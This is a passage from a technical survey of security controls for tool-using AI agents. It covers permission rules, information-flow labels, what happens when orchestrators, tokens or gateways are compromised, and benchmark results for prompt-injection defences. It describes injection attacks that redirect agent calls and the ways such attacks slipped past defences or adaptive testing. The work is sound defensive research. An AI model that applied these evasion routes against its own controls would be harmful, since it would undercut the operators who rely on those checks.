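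The published matching procedure also seems stricter than Ji and colleagues intend. They use a wildcard to cover indirect routes, but the procedure compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. Read literally, it would miss the text-message attack, in which two agents stand between the tool that reads the message and the tool that removes Slack. A working version has to let one wildcard match several agents.

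SEAgent does not protect against a tool that secretly does more than its label indicates, because Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted software kit. They report that no attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, but those tests also assumed correct labels. A language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. On 80 tools, the model and the human reviewers agreed closely overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement on sensitivity was lower, at 0.77. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low sensitivity, while the reviewers chose moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Three of the four rules ignore tools with low sensitivity, so rating a tool too low can keep those rules from applying to it.

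The record of the path must also be accurate. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found few reports of records that reveal tampering.

SEAgent clears both its graph and the agent's context after each user request. If it kept the graph, an old web search could make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. Clearing only the graph would leave instructions from the old search in the context, where they could still influence the agent without appearing in the graph. A language model then selects any earlier messages or results that the new request needs, and SEAgent restores them with arrows from their original sources. The model can't rewrite these entries, so untrusted text keeps its label.

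### Permissions that an agent may not hold together

Suresh and Gao take a simpler approach to combinations in AgentCap. A policy author sorts permissions into groups and lists groups that no session may hold together. The last of the policy engine's seven checks enforces these rules. For example, if an agent can read customer records, the engine could refuse it permission to send external messages.

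For this to prevent a leak, the engine must track the permissions the agent has already used as well as the tokens that are still valid, because the records remain in the agent's context after the token expires.

A program can check these rules before anyone uses the system. AgentCap's analyzer examines every pair of permissions for any permitted pair that connects sensitive data to an outside channel. A customer-service policy with eight permissions prohibited six of the 28 possible pairs, and the analyzer reported no such connection among the rest. It also found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because a permission required beforehand conflicted with one of the prohibitions. Finding such conflicts is useful because operators may switch off a policy that makes legitimate work impossible.

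Rules about pairs also block some safe actions. If a rule forbids using three groups together, AgentCap forbids every pair among them, including safe pairs. A ban on both reading customer records and sending email also stops an agent from emailing a customer their own record.

### Permissions spread across several agents

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss a dangerous pair of permissions if one agent can read the data and another can send it. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to look for such pairs at the design stage. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions span a large enough part of the organization. Parisel then treats each agent as having its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following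 the arrows.

To measure the span between two resources, Parisel arranges the organization as a tree and uses

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest division that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. In the worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Parisel chooses this value as the threshold for drawing an arrow.

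The analysis then looks for three situations:

- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- Influence connects agents to two areas that the organization wants to keep apart.

In one case from the example, an agent requesting a release writes to a queue of evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to approve it. The analysis flags the pair because the first agent can shape the evidence behind the approval, even though it can't approve anything itself.

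Parisel presents the method as a way to find designs that need review. A flag doesn't show that data has moved or that an attack would work. The method can also miss cases where two agents in one department could combine their permissions harmfully, because the distance between their resources can fall below the threshold. In the example, the deciding agent writes its decision to a queue that the requesting agent reads, but the method draws no arrow in that direction because both resources used in that calculation are in the same part of Finance, at a distance of about 0.014.

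### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to the data itself. In the version described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, one label lists who may read the data and another shows whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter labels. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

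{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A summary of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. Before a tool call, a program can check that every recipient is allowed to read the data and, if the call has serious consequences, that no untrusted text influenced it. With these checks, an agent can email a customer's record to that customer but not to a stranger. A ban on holding permissions both to read customer records and to send email would block both messages.

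With these labels, one untrusted email in an agent's context can make every later decision untrusted. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, addresses this by storing such content in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can put that name in a message, and FIDES inserts the content when the call runs. A policy can then require that the recipient come from a trusted context while allowing untrusted text in the body. If the planner needs information about the content, it can query a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because an attacker can hardly convey instructions through it.

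CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Its planner decides the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model processes text. Ji and colleagues found that an attacker could still change an argument in a planned call. In their test, a homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Injected text in the message substituted the attacker's ID, so the call gave the attacker access. A rule that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the genuine request if every message counted as untrusted. The trust labels would need to distinguish the daughter's messages from a stranger's.

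Labels on data also don't cover everything an agent reveals. Suppose an agent reads a confidential record and then comments on one of two public issues depending on what it found. The comment may contain no confidential text, but someone who knows how the agent chooses can learn something about the record from which issue it commented on. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect flows from their guarantee. Preventing them would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read something secret, which they consider too restrictive in practice.

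## What fails when the orchestrator or its credentials are compromised

Most designs described so far assume that an attacker can influence only what the model reads. But attackers also steal tokens and break into the services that store them. How much a separate check can still prevent depends on which component the attacker controls.

Suppose the commenting agent's calls pass through a gateway on another machine. The gateway holds the GitLab token and permits comments only on issue 745. The table below shows which protections remain in designs like this one, depending on which parts the attacker controls.

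| What the attacker controls | What a separate check can still prevent | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Calls that break a rule | Control over which permitted calls the agent makes |
| The orchestrator's process | Calls beyond the authority of the credentials it can use | Checks inside the process, secrets stored there and the reliability of what it reports |
| A bearer token | Calls the token doesn't permit | Any rule that only the gateway applies, if the tool accepts the token directly |
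| A holder's private key | Calls outside the tokens bound to that key | Assurance that the real agent signed the call |
| The token issuer or policy store | Only what another component forbids independently | Every guarantee that rests on the issuer's signature or the stored rules |
| The enforcement point | Calls that the tool itself refuses | The check, and any tool credentials kept with it |
| A tool, registry or directory | Calls that break rules that don't depend on it | The link between the approved call and its real effect |

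### Only the text the model reads

Suresh and Gao designed AgentCap to defend against an attacker who plants instructions in documents, tool results or messages between agents. Shivakumar and colleagues make a similar assumption for Agenra. Such an attacker may control which calls the model proposes, their arguments and their order. The check still blocks every call that breaks a rule, because text can't change the rules or the program that applies them.

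The attacker can still misuse whatever the rules permit. Niyikiza lists this among the threats that the draft token standard doesn't mitigate. A token restricts tools and arguments, but not which permitted calls an agent makes or how often. An instruction hidden in issue 745 could therefore lead the agent to post fifty comments there. Niyikiza recommends adding rate limits, logs and monitoring of the agent's behavior.

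AgentCap's single-call tokens and Agenra's quotas directly limit repeated tool calls. In Agenra, an attempt counts against the quota even if the tool then fails, because the monitor may be unable to detect whether a message went out. This prevents an attacker from gaining an extra attempt by causing an error, but it also prevents a legitimate agent from retrying after a real fault unless the quota allows it.

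### The orchestrator's process

An attacker who runs code inside the orchestrator can make tool calls without going through the model, read any secrets in the orchestrator's process, and disable any permission check that runs there as a library. In the GitLab example, the gateway would still block deletion of the project, because both the rule and the GitLab token are on another machine. But the attacker could post anything under issue 745 and read everything the orchestrator handles.

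With Niyikiza's tokens, a compromised helper agent has only the authority of the token it holds and can't derive a broader one. A compromised orchestrator is more dangerous because its token usually covers the whole task, and it can choose how to narrow that authority. Suppose the user asked for a comment on issue 745, and the orchestrator's token permits comments on every issue in the project. The orchestrator could give a helper a token for issue 746 alone, and that token would satisfy all six of the draft's invariants because it permits less than its parent.

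Niyikiza acknowledges that an intermediate agent can narrow a token in a way that serves an attacker. The draft limits chain length partly for this reason, since the enforcement point must rely on every agent in the chain to pass on the right authority.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows how hostile code can enter an orchestrator. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs call language models, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically because they depend on it. An attacker used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appear to have included a program designed to collect:

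- environment variables, which are settings that often contain keys;
- SSH keys, which give access to other machines;
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services;
- tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers;
- database passwords.

The attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, because the image specified exact versions of the software it needed. Systems that automatically installed the newest version were at risk.

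PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM estimated the exposure at about 40 minutes, but told anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. The download count doesn't show how many organizations lost secrets, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

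Rules on tool calls would not have stopped this theft, since the malicious code could read secrets without calling a tool. Moving the tool credentials to a gateway would have left fewer secrets in the orchestrator's process, but the orchestrator would still have needed a credential for the gateway. An attacker could use that credential to make any call the gateway permits.

### Why one orchestrator can hold many users' authority

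An orchestrator that works for a whole company may need access to every employee's email and calendar. If it stores a token for each person, code that controls the process can use all of them. Let A(u) be the set of tool calls that the stored credentials for user u permit. The attacker can then make any call in

A(u₁) ∪ A(u₂) ∪ … ∪ A(uₙ)

This is true even if each token is narrowly scoped and the orchestrator normally keeps its users apart. An instruction injected into one user's session usually reaches only that user's tokens, unless the agent itself has broader authority.

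Issuing tokens only when users start a task reduces the number an attacker can steal at once, but an attacker who remains in the process can collect new ones as users start more tasks. AgentCap binds each token to an agent and a session, so an agent can't use a token issued to another agent or for another session. This doesn't protect the tokens from code that controls the process holding them all.

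The same concentration occurs at companies that run software for other companies. Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for its customers. In *Security Disclosure* (2026), its chief technology officer, Allam, reported that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of several customer organizations in a single break-in. Allam did not specify what the variables contained.

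### Correct rules applied to false information

A gateway can apply its rules correctly and still approve the wrong call if the orchestrator supplies false information. AgentCap's decisions depend on several facts from outside its policy engine.

| Information | How AgentCap uses it | What a false value could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | To check that the right agent is presenting a token | Make one agent's call appear to come from another |
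| The session | To prevent an agent from holding certain permissions together | Make one task look like two unrelated sessions |
| The source of an argument | To refuse a payment recipient found only in untrusted text | Make an attacker's account appear to come from the user |
| The outcome of a call | To lower the agent's trust score after an anomaly | Make suspicious behavior count as normal |

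Suresh and Gao exclude most of these failures by assuming that the wrapper can be trusted and that the operator correctly sets the labels for sources and outcomes, which they treat as security-critical. These assumptions are reasonable if the wrapper runs separately from the orchestrator. If the two share a process, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can also control the information the policy engine receives. AgentCap would still lower the trust score after each refusal, because the policy engine records refusals itself.

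Text alone can sometimes falsify the source of information too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged, because it trusted text that claimed to identify the source. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it closed this gap. This fix depends on the code that makes the link, and Shah and Kathrotia exclude a compromised harness, their term for all the code that runs between model calls.

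Agenra similarly depends on the application at the start of a task, when the application turns the user's request into structured rules and keeps a hash of them. An auditor can use the hash to confirm which rules the monitor applied, but not whether the user wanted them. If a compromised application installed a rule for issue 746, the monitor would enforce it.

An enforcement point is less vulnerable to false information from the orchestrator if it gets important facts from another source. For example, it could require a token from the company's identity provider that identifies the user. A compromised orchestrator could not then invent a user, but it could still use a logged-in user's token to make a call that user never requested. Preventing this would require evidence that the user had approved that particular call. Niyikiza allows signed approvals as an extension but leaves their format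 and rules to other specifications.

### A stolen bearer token

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. If a thief copies the GitLab token from the gateway and sends it directly to GitLab, the call bypasses the gateway. GitLab will still refuse anything the token doesn't permit, but limits enforced only at the gateway no longer apply. If the token covers every issue in the project, the thief can comment on all of them.

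The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft shows how far such a compromise can reach. Salesloft's Drift product provides an AI chatbot for company websites, and customers can connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, attackers accessed Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections.

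*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Because the tokens were valid, the attackers did not need to mislead the chatbot's model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

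Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted to find more credentials. The attackers searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. A token that could only read Salesforce records could therefore expose credentials for systems that Salesforce's permissions don't cover. Operators who judge a token by the actions it permits may overlook the secrets in the data it can read.

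Google later found that on August 9 the attackers had also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens covered only accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not have used them to reach other accounts at the same companies.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens on August 20, including refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google issued a public warning on August 26. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable other keys exposed in customers' Salesforce data, and customers who relied on Salesloft's notice had little reason to search for them.

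### A stolen private key

Niyikiza's tokens require proof of possession, so a thief who copies a token but not its holder's private key can't use it to make calls. The token may still reveal which tools and files the agent can use.

If the thief also has the private key, the enforcement point can't distinguish the thief from the agent. The thief can use all the authority in that agent's tokens but can't broaden it. Niyikiza's draft doesn't cover revocation, so an operator who hasn't added a way to revoke tokens must either wait for them to expire or stop trusting the issuer's key.

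Keeping the key in a separate secure module, as Subramanian and Sengupta propose, can prevent an attacker from copying it. An attacker whose code controls the agent may still be able to get signatures from the module, but only until the operator removes that code. A copied key would keep working elsewhere even after the removal.

Niyikiza also recommends separate private keys for the component that plans a task and the component that calls tools. The planner would derive a token for the tool-calling component's key. An attacker who took over the tool-calling component could not use the planner's broader token. An attacker who took over the planner could not sign as the tool-calling component, so investigators could tell which of the two had made a call.

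This separation offers limited protection against a compromised planner because the draft's verification rules don't distinguish planners from components that call tools. The planner can present its own token and make any call that token permits, unless the operator adds a rule against this.

### The token issuer and the policy store

An attacker who steals an issuer's signing key can create new tokens and choose the authority they grant. The enforcement point will still find that the signatures are valid and that derived tokens are narrower than their parents. According to Niyikiza, the draft has no mechanism to detect or restrict a malicious issuer. Short token lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can keep signing new tokens.

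Uppala assumes a trusted issuer for the same reason. The proxy reads each agent's role from a signed token, so anyone with the signing key could create a token for any role. An analytics agent could then receive the tools meant for payments, and both of the proxy's checks would approve their use.

The remedy is to replace the signing key and reissue the root tokens. Niyikiza recommends that enforcement points support a configurable set of trusted keys, so that an operator can replace one without stopping the service. The draft does not specify how to inform enforcement points that a key is no longer safe. Niyikiza also suggests remote attestation, in which a machine provides evidence about its software and hardware. This could help detect an altered issuer, but it would not by itself reveal that an unaltered one had granted too much authority.

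Agenra checks every action against two sets of permissions, the user's and the application's, which protects against a change to only one set. If someone raises the user's limit from one message to two but the application's limit remains at one, the second message fails. However, the application installs both sets, so an attacker who controls the application can change both.

#### A token that could change the rules

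Sometimes an attacker can reach the policy store with an agent's ordinary credential. In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published, in a public repository, the master key to a deployment of its Agent Platform, which it uses to run agents. Staff quickly removed the key and noted that it needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used it to enter the platform on October 10, according to LiteLLM's account, reported in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

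The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. That job needs little authority, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and nobody had restricted it. It gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository in the organization, including the power to override the rules protecting the code and to alter the release process. The attacker also obtained two engineers' tokens.

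LiteLLM normally requires one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, it had relaxed this rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used two engineers' tokens, one for each step, to publish a malicious version on October 21. PyPI quarantined it about an hour and 45 minutes later.

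The attacker combined two people's authority to satisfy a rule meant to require two people. Requiring the physical device would have made this harder, because stealing another token would not have been enough. A GitHub token that could only propose changes would also have helped, since it could not have altered the release process. The attacker might still have proposed harmful changes, but someone would have had a chance to review them.

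### The enforcement point

If an attacker controls the enforcement point, the rules no longer restrict anything. Niyikiza notes that an enforcement point that skips verification or accepts forged tokens provides no security, regardless of token format. AgentCap's guarantee likewise depends on its policy engine, gateway and signing keys being intact.

The damage is greater if the gateway also holds the tools' credentials, because a successful attack can expose them all. In the GitLab example, the attacker could use the stored token to ignore the rule about issue 745, and would be limited only by the permissions that GitLab itself enforces.

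A breach in October 2026 showed this weakness in Console, an optional hosted service from the coding-agent maker OpenCode. Console passes a team's requests to language models using an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key that the team has stored there, so members can use the models without seeing the key. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), an intruder reached an older system and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console's users. The breach did not affect keys that people kept only in OpenCode's programs on their own machines.

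Some users reported unauthorized charges, one of them for $1,700. OpenCode had not confirmed that the intruder copied or used any key.

A team can set a budget in Console, but it covers only requests that pass through Console. A thief could avoid it by using a stolen key to call OpenAI directly. A spending limit at OpenAI would still apply, because every request made with the key has to reach OpenAI. Operators who rely on a gateway to limit spending therefore have reason to set a second limit at the service. Giving each tool its own key would also reduce the damage from one stolen key and make misuse easier to trace.

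### A tool, its registry or a directory

A misbehaving tool can cause the wrong effect even when the check correctly approves the call. A compromised commenting tool might receive an approved call for issue 745 and post to issue 746. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for acting on the resource the call identifies. Shivakumar and colleagues similarly assume that tools have only the effects their developers declared. If that assumption fails, the tool is limited only by the authority it has over other systems.

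A registry, which stores the tools' names, descriptions and tags, can cause a similar failure. Uppala assumes nobody has tampered with it. Both proxy checks rely on the registry's tags, so an attacker who retagged a payments tool as "analytics" would make it available to analytics agents, and the second check would not catch the change.

Agenra illustrates the problem with a company's address directory. An agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. The monitor takes her address from a designated field in the directory instead of letting the agent choose it, so injected text cannot substitute another recipient. However, an attacker who compromises the directory can make it return the attacker's address, and the monitor will approve the message because the rule is to use whatever the directory returns.

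The other rules still limit the harm. The monitor won't release the confidential report, because one rule allows only public data to leave by email. It also won't approve a second message. If the agent looks Alice up again and receives a different address, Agenra cancels the stored address and doesn't accept the new one. This check can reveal a directory that changes its answer during the task, but not one that returns the same wrong address every time.

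Shivakumar and colleagues distinguish the designated directory field from ordinary text that a tool retrieves. The monitor can label a page returned by a trusted search tool as untrusted, since an attacker may have written it, but it can't do the same with the directory's address because the task needs some authoritative source.

### Ending the attacker's access

An operator's first task after discovering a stolen credential is to disable it. A short-lived credential can expire before anyone notices the theft. PyPI's older publishing tokens remain valid for a long time, so a thief can wait before using one. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token to an approved release process. LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack.

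Expiry protects best when a thief has only a copy of the credential. LiteLLM's Agent Platform key still worked 136 days after its publication. A key that lasted an hour would have been useless to the October attacker. But a short-lived token offers little protection if the attacker controls the program that requests new ones. If LiteLLM was still using Trusted Publishers in October, the attacker could have obtained a fresh token through the altered release process.

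Revocation can take effect sooner, but it has to happen where a service decides whether to accept the credential. LiteLLM removed its master key from public view without invalidating it, and deleting an OpenAI key from OpenCode Console leaves the key valid at OpenAI. In both cases, a thief who already has the key can still use it.

The holder of a token may also have used it to issue more tokens or find other credentials. AgentCap checks whether any token in a delegation chain has been revoked, so revoking a supervisor's token also stops the workers that received authority from it. Niyikiza suggests that a future specification could do the same for the draft's tokens, without affecting unrelated tokens held by the same agent. Neither approach can revoke an AWS key that an attacker found in a Salesforce record. After the March attack, LiteLLM therefore advised affected users to replace every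 credential on their systems, whether or not LiteLLM had used it.

### Logs that the attacker can't rewrite

To find out which credentials an attacker used, investigators need a record that the attacker could not alter. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing records of an agent's actions where the agent can't write to them. Each record includes a hash of the one before it. If rᵢ is the content of record i and H is the hash function, then

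hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. Someone who can rewrite the whole store could recalculate all the later hashes, so Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator with that power from their threat model. They also exclude a compromised harness, because it could write false records. Even an uncompromised harness can't record actions that an agent takes through an unlogged route.

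In AgentCap, the code that decides on a request also creates the audit record, using the same details. If the policy engine issues a token, it adds the record's identifier to the token before signing it, so an investigator can trace the token back to the decision that allowed it. Creating the record in the same code prevents a developer from forgetting to log a decision, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the policy engine.

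The service that receives the calls can also keep a log, which is useful after a token theft because it can include calls that never passed through the orchestrator or the gateway. The attackers in the Drift theft deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, which Larsen and colleagues advised customers to examine. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker also deleted records of the release runs.

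## Measured effects on attacks, useful work and speed

Most published tests of tool-side access control assume an attacker who controls only text the agent reads. They measure both how often the attacker reaches a goal and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes, because blocking every call would stop every attack on the agent's tools but also prevent it from using them for the user's tasks. The three most widely used benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), don't simulate a stolen token or a compromised orchestrator.

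### What the benchmarks count

AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal in one of four simulated settings: banking, travel, Slack, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Version 1.2.2 has 949 cases. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether, for example, money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model to judge the outcome. A separate check determines whether the agent completed the user's task.

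Some of AgentDojo's checks also read the record of tool calls, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). This can distort the results of an access-control test. The check for one Slack attack looks for the attacker's call in the record, so it would count the attack as successful even if Progent had blocked the call. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand.

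InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases. In each, the agent receives a prepared tool result containing the attacker's text, and the attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action, such as sending the attacker private data. ASB covers ten scenarios, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, compared these benchmarks with a harder one of their own, also called AgentDyn.

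| Benchmark | Average number of tools available | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 |
| ASB | 3 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 20 | 3.5 |
| AgentDyn | 33 | 7.1 |

A good policy is easier to write for an agent with two or three tools than for one with thirty, so results on InjecAgent and ASB are weak evidence of how well access control would work for agents with many tools.

### The designers' own results

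| System | Benchmark and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | Reported as maintained |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
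| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | Down 3.9 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | Down 2.0 points |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | Measured on other tasks |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent | 7% to 46%, depending on the type of attack | 0% | Measured on other tasks |

In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. The system automatically approved every policy expansion the model requested. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, but on ASB they wrote no rules. With policy updates switched off on AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from rules the model wrote before it read any of the attacker's text.

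AgentCap's losses in useful work amount to a few tasks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so a drop of 3.1 percentage points is three tasks and a drop of 7.2 is seven. On InjecAgent, where Suresh and Gao used 51 clean tasks, the drops were two tasks and one task. They ran each test once, so chance could explain differences this small.

AgentCap's policies had gaps. Suresh and Gao finalized them before the tests, and on AgentDojo they let through 5.09% of attacks when GPT-4o ran the agent. The 0% with GPT-5.4 may only mean that the model didn't propose the calls that the policies would have missed. An attacker who got it to propose them might still succeed.

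SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured useful work on different benchmarks. On API-Bank, which has no attacks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, which broke the rule against letting untrusted text lead to a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but strangers can edit it, which is a good reason not to. On the second benchmark, they turned the rules off because a language model was simulating the tools. Neither test shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks an agent could complete under the rules that stopped every attack.

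### Attacks that got through

Suresh and Gao sorted the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o into three groups:

- **Text-only goals.** The attacker wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as a false recommendation. No harmful tool call took place, so AgentCap had nothing to block.
- **Arguments without a rule.** The attacker chose a value that the policy did not restrict. For example, the banking policy checks the source of a payment's recipient, but the published rule doesn't do the same for the amount.
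- **Unlabelled fields.** The policy restricted the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

A better policy could stop attacks in the second and third groups. Suresh and Gao suggest extending AgentCap's analyzer to find these policy gaps before deployment. Text-only attacks need another kind of defence, and Shi and colleagues also exclude them from Progent's scope.

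Most of Progent's failures on ASB had a different cause. The model that wrote the policy allowed the attacker's tools because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and they seemed relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, attack success fell to 0%. The operator who installs the tools would normally know which ones to trust, but a model reading their descriptions may not.

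### Conflicting measurements of Progent

Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintains the agent's usefulness. Suresh and Gao got a less favourable result when they ran the released version of Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With no attack, the agent completed 66 of 97 tasks (68.04%) under Progent and 76 (78.35%) under AgentCap. Under attack, it completed 59.64% and 74.88%, respectively. They explain that Progent's policies often allowed only argument values the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

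Part of the difference comes from who wrote the policies and when. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves, after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks. They did not write rules against particular attack texts or change the policies after seeing results, but they knew what users would ask for. Progent's model had to write a policy for each request as it came in. A company that uses an agent only to process invoices could prepare as Suresh and Gao did, but the operator of a general assistant could not.

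The two teams also counted different attacks. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks meant to make the agent prefer another hotel, because they considered these outside Progent's purpose. Suresh and Gao included both, which account for 40 of the 949 cases because the travel setting has 20 user tasks. If all 40 succeeded, they would add about four percentage points to the attack success rate. That could explain why Suresh and Gao found that Progent's rate was about the same as AgentCap's 5%, while Shi and colleagues reported 1.0% for Progent.

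Two other teams have tested Progent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. This team had no part in building Progent, but one of the ten defences, ROPE, is their own. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, both to run the agent and to write the policies. This second team works for LaunchSafe, which makes security tools for agents.

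| Test of Progent | Model that wrote the policies | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Reported as maintained |
| Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | From 81% to 68% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo without the workspace tasks | GPT-4o | Down 3.5 to 10.6 points, depending on the agent's model |
| Narisetty and colleagues, 24 AgentDojo tasks under attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | From 45.2% to 27.1% |
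| Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | From 46.7% to 6.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | From 36.7% to 1.7% |

On AgentDojo, the loss of useful work under Progent ranged from slight to substantial and was largest when a small model wrote the policies. On AgentDyn, the agent could do almost no useful work. Li and colleagues also saw a sharp drop on AgentDyn, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for a larger set of tools.

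Every AgentDyn task also requires the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way, and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so AgentDojo contains few requests like the one to carry out Alice's to-do list.

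Filtering the list of tools can also affect useful work. Uppala gave three models 140 legitimate requests each, first with all the tools visible and then with only the authorized ones. Filtering raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 59.3% to 48.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate changed little. The proxy never refused an authorized call, so the differences came from how each model chose among the tools it could see.

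### Attacks that adapt

A defence may do well against a benchmark's fixed attack texts because its designers could study them. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study of twelve defences that mostly tried to detect or resist injected text. The designers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

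Ma and colleagues had a program revise the attacker's text over six rounds, guided only by how many times earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, attack success against one injection-detection filter rose from 0% to 28.0%. Against Progent, it fell from 8.2% to 7.7%. On three of the other four models, the revised attack did slightly better against Progent than the fixed one, but its success rate never exceeded 5% on any of the four. Progent's check on a tool call doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is, which probably explains much of why revising the text helped so little.

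These rates may understate what a determined attacker could do. To save money, Ma and colleagues had a cheaper model write Progent's policies while the program revised its attacks, then used GPT-4o in the final test. They also required the program to produce new text, even when an existing attack worked better. They ran each test once and caution against drawing conclusions from small differences.

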